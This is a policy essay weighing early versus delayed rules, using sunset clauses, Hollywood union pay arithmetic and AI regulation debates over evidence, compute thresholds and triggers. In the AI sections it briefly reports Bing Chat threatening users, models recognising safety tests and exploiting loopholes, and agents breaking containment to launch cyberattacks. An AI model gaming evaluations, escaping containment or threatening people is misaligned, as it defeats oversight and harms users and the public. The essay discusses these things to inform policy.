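An expiry date has little effect if nothing stops when it passes. *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*, by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), explains that Congress can keep funding programmes whose authorisations have expired, and that it requires CBO to list them every year. ExecutiveGov reported that CBO found 1,118 authorisations for federal spending that had expired before fiscal year 2022, and that about 44% of the expired authorisations it identified had lapsed more than ten years earlier.

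Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, looked mainly at emergency laws on terrorism and Covid-19. They conclude that an expiry date is an effective safeguard only if the clause is well drafted and comes with a substantive review. Australian regulations expire after ten years unless the government exempts them or defers their expiry, and an official review found the system effective overall.

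The cigarette act of 1965 allows an unusually direct comparison, because only one of its two bars on warnings had an expiry date. That date forced Congress to return to the subject, while the other bar is still in force. Congress then added a permanent limit on state advertising rules, so the deadline led to a decision but didn't guarantee a good one. The directors' internet terms of 2008 also had a deadline, and the download rates for films stayed the same after it passed.

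Temporary terms can also influence behaviour after they expire. *After the sunset* argues that temporary laws can do this because some of the behaviour they affect doesn't depend on enforcement. This would be welcome if companies had adopted a useful safety practice, but less so if they had grown used to paying writers a low rate.

### What the unpaid years cost

Suppose a new market brings in 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 over six years, a total of 630. A union that gets 1% from the start earns 6.3. If it first accepts a three-year study with no pay, it can share only in the remaining 560. To earn the same 6.3, it needs a rate of 1.125% (6.3 ÷ 560). The study covers half the period but only a ninth of the revenue, so a slightly higher rate makes up for the unpaid years.

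If revenue multiplies by g each year, the rate that the union needs after a three-year wait, over the same six years, is:

later share = early share × (1 + 1/g³)

| Annual change in revenue | Part of six-year revenue that falls in the study | Later share needed to match 1% from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 4% | 1.04% |
| Doubles | 11% | 1.125% |
| Grows 50% | 23% | 1.30% |
| Grows 20% | 37% | 1.58% |
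| Stays flat | 50% | 2.00% |
| Shrinks 20% | 66% | 2.95% |

A union loses little by waiting in a market that doubles every year, but to make up for the delay it would need to double its rate in a flat market and nearly triple it in a shrinking one. Sharp growth may also end soon after the study does. Home video income eventually collapsed, and a union that had waited through the best years could never have recovered what it lost.

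People who need money now also value later income less. Dividing g by one plus the annual rate at which they discount later income accounts for this. In the market that doubles, a discount rate of 10% raises the necessary share to 1.17%, and a rate of 50%, which might apply to a writer who is behind on rent, raises it to 1.42%.

An overrun is worse, because the union needs 1.31% afterwards if the study takes four years instead of three, and 1.97% if it takes five. Open-ended talks are therefore much riskier than a study with a firm end date, even when the first few years cost almost nothing.

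New terms in Hollywood often cover only new work, which weakens the case for waiting longer. If programmes made during the study brought in half the revenue of the last three years, and no payments were made on them, the union would need 2.25% of the other half.

Without such complications, the later rate matters more than the unpaid years when growth is fast. Suppose that waiting weakens the union and it settles for 0.8%. It then earns 4.48, which is 1.82 less than if it had signed at the start for 1%. The lower rate accounts for 1.12 of that loss and the unpaid years for 0.70. The studios still have an interest in delay, since the sums they keep are largest when the market is taking off, but the revenue still to come is much larger.

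Signing early can cost a union more than waiting. A union that accepts 0.5% at the start and can never revise it earns 3.15 over the six years, while one that waits and then gets 1% earns 5.6. Signing early is good advice if the union can get a decent rate or can improve a poor one later. Writers improved their low early pay for streaming, but not their disc formula.

A union can't easily predict how waiting will affect its bargaining strength. A study might have given the writers better evidence in 2010, and they would have kept their right to strike. But the studios' offer on the eve of the 2007 strike would have left much original internet work outside the union's contract. A union that isn't sure of a good rate may therefore do best to insist on coverage first and accept a temporary rate, as the directors did in 2008.

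### Whether having no terms also locks in

Pierson's argument also applies to the absence of a rule, because delay can change what a later rule achieves. He cites the economic historian Douglass North's remark that if a society's institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. DuPont largely stopped looking for CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation receded, so the companies knew less about the alternatives when governments later wanted them. Similarly, any payment that the writers win later may not cover AI training licences that studios sell before 2030.

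Delay did not always have this effect. Rich countries gave up CFCs quickly after using them for decades, and American power stations cut their emissions cheaply after ten years of argument over acid rain. These industries had substitutes or cheaper methods available. Limiting a chemical or a pollutant was also easier than taking away a service that people use every day, and a higher age limit for social media would now take such a service away from many teenagers.

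The thesis that a lack of terms becomes hard to change is therefore right about some markets, but "no terms" is often a misleading description of them. For AI training licences, copyright law already supplies a term, and it favours the studio. Pierson warns that small differences in power can widen when one side can shape the rules, so the side without a favourable default has more reason to worry about delay. The other side risks making an early concession that it can't take back.

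### The limits of the comparison

Ten cases can't establish how often early terms become locked in, especially when people remember these cases because something notable happened. Suppose that out of 100 early terms, 10 become locked in and negotiators quietly revise the other 90. If historians and journalists write about half of the locked-in terms and one in thirty of the revised ones, a reader will find five locked-in terms and three revised ones. Lock-in will look like the usual outcome even though it happens only a tenth of the time. The same bias affects the record on studies, because people write little about a committee that reported on time and led to a sensible rule.

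The cases are also less separate than they appear in the table, because four of the ten involve the same unions and studios bargaining over successive versions of the same contracts. The newest terms are too recent to show whether they will last, so California's 11 months can't be compared fairly with home video's 40 years. And a rule may last because it still works. For example, the rate for online rentals has stayed at 1.2%, but writers still earn more when the licence fee rises.

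A stronger test would follow every new term in a set of contracts or laws from the day it began, including those since forgotten. Bar-Siman-Tov's count comes closest, but it covers only laws in one country that had an expiry date, and most of them had nothing to do with new technology.

Lessons about pay may not apply to safety either. A union that loses three years of residuals can recover the money through back pay or a higher rate, which is why the model has a break-even point. A stronger warning later could not undo the harm to a smoker who developed lung cancer before the first one, and some harm from AI might also be irreversible. The people at risk from a dangerous product often take no part in the negotiations, so they can't say what later improvement would make the wait worthwhile.

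## What the speed of AI means for when to set rules

Five days before California's governor vetoed the state's AI safety bill in September 2024, 17 researchers published a short paper, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They argued that a major law could do more harm than good if legislators didn't clearly understand the risk it addressed. Their priorities were research on risks, more openness from developers and an early warning system for dangerous models.

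The best argument for studying AI before setting rules concerns marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. If people can learn to grow a pathogen just as well from a library book as from a chatbot, a rule for chatbots imposes a burden and prevents very little. A legislature can't tell whether this is the case until it has measured the added danger.

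Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted a sudden rise in such calls that year and pointed out that they implied California's bill was not based on evidence.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that a high bar for evidence can itself delay action, because the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Other harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and some have no precedent, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth mission after nine successful ones.

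They also complained that five of the 17 researchers had commercial affiliations that the 2024 paper did not list, including a senior post at Meta and co-founder stakes in AI start-ups. The paper's website later acknowledged unlisted affiliations without saying what they were. The criticism of the disclosure is fair, but it doesn't make the argument about marginal risk wrong.

The more useful part of Casper and colleagues' reply distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, as a ban on an ingredient does for a food company. Process rules limit how the developer does it, for instance by requiring the equivalent of a nutrition label. They accept that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those rules produce the missing evidence.

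On this point the two sides are closer than they sound. The 2024 paper also favoured transparency and suggested that a registry of capable models might help. Five of its authors later worked on California's expert report, in which Bommasani and colleagues recommended disclosure and accident reporting. The two sides now disagree mostly about order. The 2024 paper called for more study first of which developers to cover and what they should reveal, while Casper and colleagues would require disclosure now and adjust the requirement later.

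*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an international scientific review written with more than 100 experts, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs the review and co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel that described much the same dilemma in July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

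Some of the evidence about AI may get worse with time, because models increasingly recognise safety tests and, as Bengio and colleagues report, exploit loopholes in them. That would weaken the case for waiting to set rules, which depends on evidence improving.

### Ten doublings in three years

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure by timing people on mostly software tasks, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models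 had reached 27 hours.

At that rate, the horizon would double ten times during a three-year study (36 months ÷ 3.6 months per doubling), a 1,024-fold increase. If the trend held, it would go from 27 hours to about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of work for one person. The table shows the same calculation for other periods and for the older, slower rate.

| Period | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
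|---|---|---|
| 9 months (California's expert report) | 6 times | 2.4 times |
| 2 years (Australia's study of its under-16 rule) | 100 times | 11 times |
| 3 years (the studios' 2007 proposal) | 1,000 times | 35 times |
| 4 years (the 2026 Hollywood contracts) | 10,000 times | 116 times |

This calculation is not a forecast. Over ten years, the length of the acid rain programme, the faster rate would produce tasks that take a person millions of years, which is meaningless. Task length also doesn't measure danger, so a model that can do software tasks a thousand times longer isn't a thousand times more harmful.

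The rate seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Even so, a 10% change would turn the thousandfold growth into between 550-fold and 2,200-fold growth. The time horizons themselves were much less certain than the doubling time.

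It is less clear how far the trend applies outside METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside those companies. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure had grown much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Over three years, slower growth would matter a great deal. The gap alone would matter little if the estimates and the companies' figures rose equally fast, because 33-fold growth takes only about 18 months at METR's rate.

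AI progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Even at the slower rate, a study's findings would be out of date by the time a legislature acted on them. The safety report, which used evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control in a way that left people no clear path to regaining it. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had recently broken out of their containment and launched cyberattacks, contrary to their instructions. Those episodes may not meet the report's definition of losing control, but a legislator who had relied on its assessment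 would have needed an update within months.

Forecasts can go out of date even faster. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January she predicted the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after a new model scored about 12 hours against its predecessor's five, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very rough, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours.

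Rules go out of date for the same reason. If a law passed in 2024 had listed the safety tests developers must run, some of those tests would by now be so easy that every leading model got nearly full marks, but companies would still have to run them. The speed of the technology is therefore a reason to start making rules early and to put little detail in the statute.

### How a computing threshold ages

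Several AI laws use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models to cover. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 order and California's law both set the threshold at 10²⁶. Compute is easy to count and tends to rise with capability, so it works as a first filter, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). But Bommasani, Arora and colleagues examined the American and European thresholds in 2024 and found "no solid evidence" behind them.

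In February 2025 no known model had crossed 10²⁶ operations, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). President Trump had cancelled Biden's order the month before, so its general threshold never applied to any known finished model.

A compute threshold that only the world's largest model exceeds will cover many ordinary models a few years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, a rate of tenfold growth about every 20 months. The median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. The current number is harder to establish because no government can independently check the compute that developers report.

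The same fixed threshold can also miss models that matter. Bengio and colleagues found that gains in capability increasingly come from refining a model after its initial training and from letting it compute for longer when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold laws and found that none imposes duties based on the computing done when a model is used. It also lists ways to build a leading model while staying under the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

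California can change its compute threshold only by passing a new law, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's without one. A legislature could also make the update automatic, for instance by covering any model whose training took at least a tenth as much compute as the largest so far. The number of models covered would then stay fairly stable.

Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. If a government wants to watch the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as models improve. But the purpose may instead be to keep novices from getting help with biological weapons. A model that can give that help in 2026 will be just as dangerous in 2029, when it is no longer advanced, so raising the threshold would exempt the models the rule was meant to cover.

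Casper and colleagues defend rough thresholds for process rules by arguing that the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork, a burden they call practically negligible. That is convincing for a dozen models, but with 165, somebody in government has to read all those reports and could miss the few that matter. California limits the problem by applying its main duties only to companies with over $500 million in revenue.

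### Harm that nobody can repay

A higher rate can make up for lost pay, but new terms couldn't undo some harms from AI. Bengio and colleagues explain that when a developer publishes a model's weights, so that anyone can download and run it, the developer can't recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards more easily. If a study later finds that the model was dangerous, a new rule can cover only later models.

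Suppose that a rule costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. It pays for itself if the chance of the accident is above 0.2% a year, or one in 500:

break-even chance = $100 million ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion) = 0.2%

If the chance of an accident is 1% a year, putting the rule off for three years saves $300 million and adds about $1.5 billion in expected damage. But there is a 97% chance that no accident happens in that time, and then the delay will look sensible. A short wait without an accident is therefore weak evidence that waiting was right.

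Nobody knows whether the chance is above or below one in 500. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that such estimates mean little because there are no past cases to check them against, and that governments should not act on them. But a government that waits without an estimate is still assuming the chance is low enough that waiting costs less. Narayanan and Kapoor do have a point, because anyone can imagine a $100 billion accident for almost any technology, and a government that spent $100 million a year on each would soon run out of money. It needs some evidence to decide which risks to spend on, even if that evidence falls well short of proof.

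Many of the harms that AI laws address can be remedied. A company that wrongly rejects a job applicant can compensate them later, so delaying rules on hiring is closer to the dispute over pay. Rules can also do permanent damage. If a rule holds back an AI system that would have diagnosed patients earlier, some of them will die, and amending the rule later won't help them.

### What early rules can cost

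An early rule may aim at the wrong thing. Some legislators chose training compute as their test shortly before developers found new ways to improve a model after training. If the test is poor, companies that built their compliance around it and regulators that hired staff to enforce it may still be reluctant to start again.

The cost of complying also falls more heavily on small companies. If a safety plan and outside tests cost $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 0.4% of it on them, while a company with $10 million spends 20%. Large developers may gain from a rule that keeps smaller rivals out, which is one reason not to treat their support as proof that the rule is good.

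Casper and colleagues answer that process rules are a light burden because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do much of what they propose. That is a good reply for those three companies, but not for a new developer that has no safety staff. Rules modelled on the leaders' existing practice will also suit the leaders best. Exempting small developers would solve that problem, but it would also exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

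Another common worry is that reporting duties will lead to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if legislators concluded from the reports that heavier rules were necessary, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. They are right if the reports are read fairly. But companies that disclose the most could attract the most criticism, at least until every company has to disclose the same things.

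### Rules that can start before the evidence is in

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence, including registering advanced models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine and the United States met one, by having a government institute to study AI risks. No country they examined had fully required independent risk assessments by then. State laws have since added to the American total.

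Casper and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure has a weakness. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because a plaintiff may later read the document to a jury. A voluntary system therefore rewards a company that doesn't look too closely for dangers. They want governments to require the documents and courts to compare them with those of other developers, so that an unusually thin risk assessment would count against the company. Even then, disclosure alone doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

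A legislature that orders a study can also impose interim duties, such as forbidding developers from weakening the safety plans they have already published until the study is finished. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, so they would have to change little at first. The rule would also give them a reason to want the study finished. But it would be strictest for companies with the most ambitious plans and wouldn't apply to those without one, so it would work better alongside a minimum standard for all companies.

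A trigger sets out in advance what will happen if a particular danger appears. Several developers already use "if-then commitments" of this kind, promising stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. The 2024 paper proposed a similar blueprint for governments, which would match possible findings to responses. This approach is attractive because people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does, and those who think the danger is imaginary should expect the rule to impose almost no burden.

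If the trigger requires proof that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it brings back the high standard of evidence, and a model that recognises it is being tested may never set it off. A law could instead use the standard that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 and require safeguards unless the developer can rule out the danger. That would give the developer a reason to run better tests, but it would also apply to some harmless models, since it is hard to prove that a model can't do something. Someone other than the developer would also need to judge the result. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to check developers' own decisions about which risks are acceptable before release.

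An expiry date forces a fresh decision, but if legislators fail to make one, a safety rule may lapse with nothing to replace it. Companies that dislike the rule would then only have to block its renewal. Legislators can reduce this risk by making the basic duty permanent and putting the expiry date on the details most likely to age, such as the compute threshold or the list of tests. They can also make continued protection the default, as the Montreal Protocol did by scheduling cuts that went ahead unless governments voted to stop them.

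A fixed date alone is a crude way to decide when to revise such details. The length of tasks that AI can do could grow a hundredfold in two years, or much less if progress slows. A law could instead require a review after two years or as soon as a model shows a specified capability, whichever comes first.
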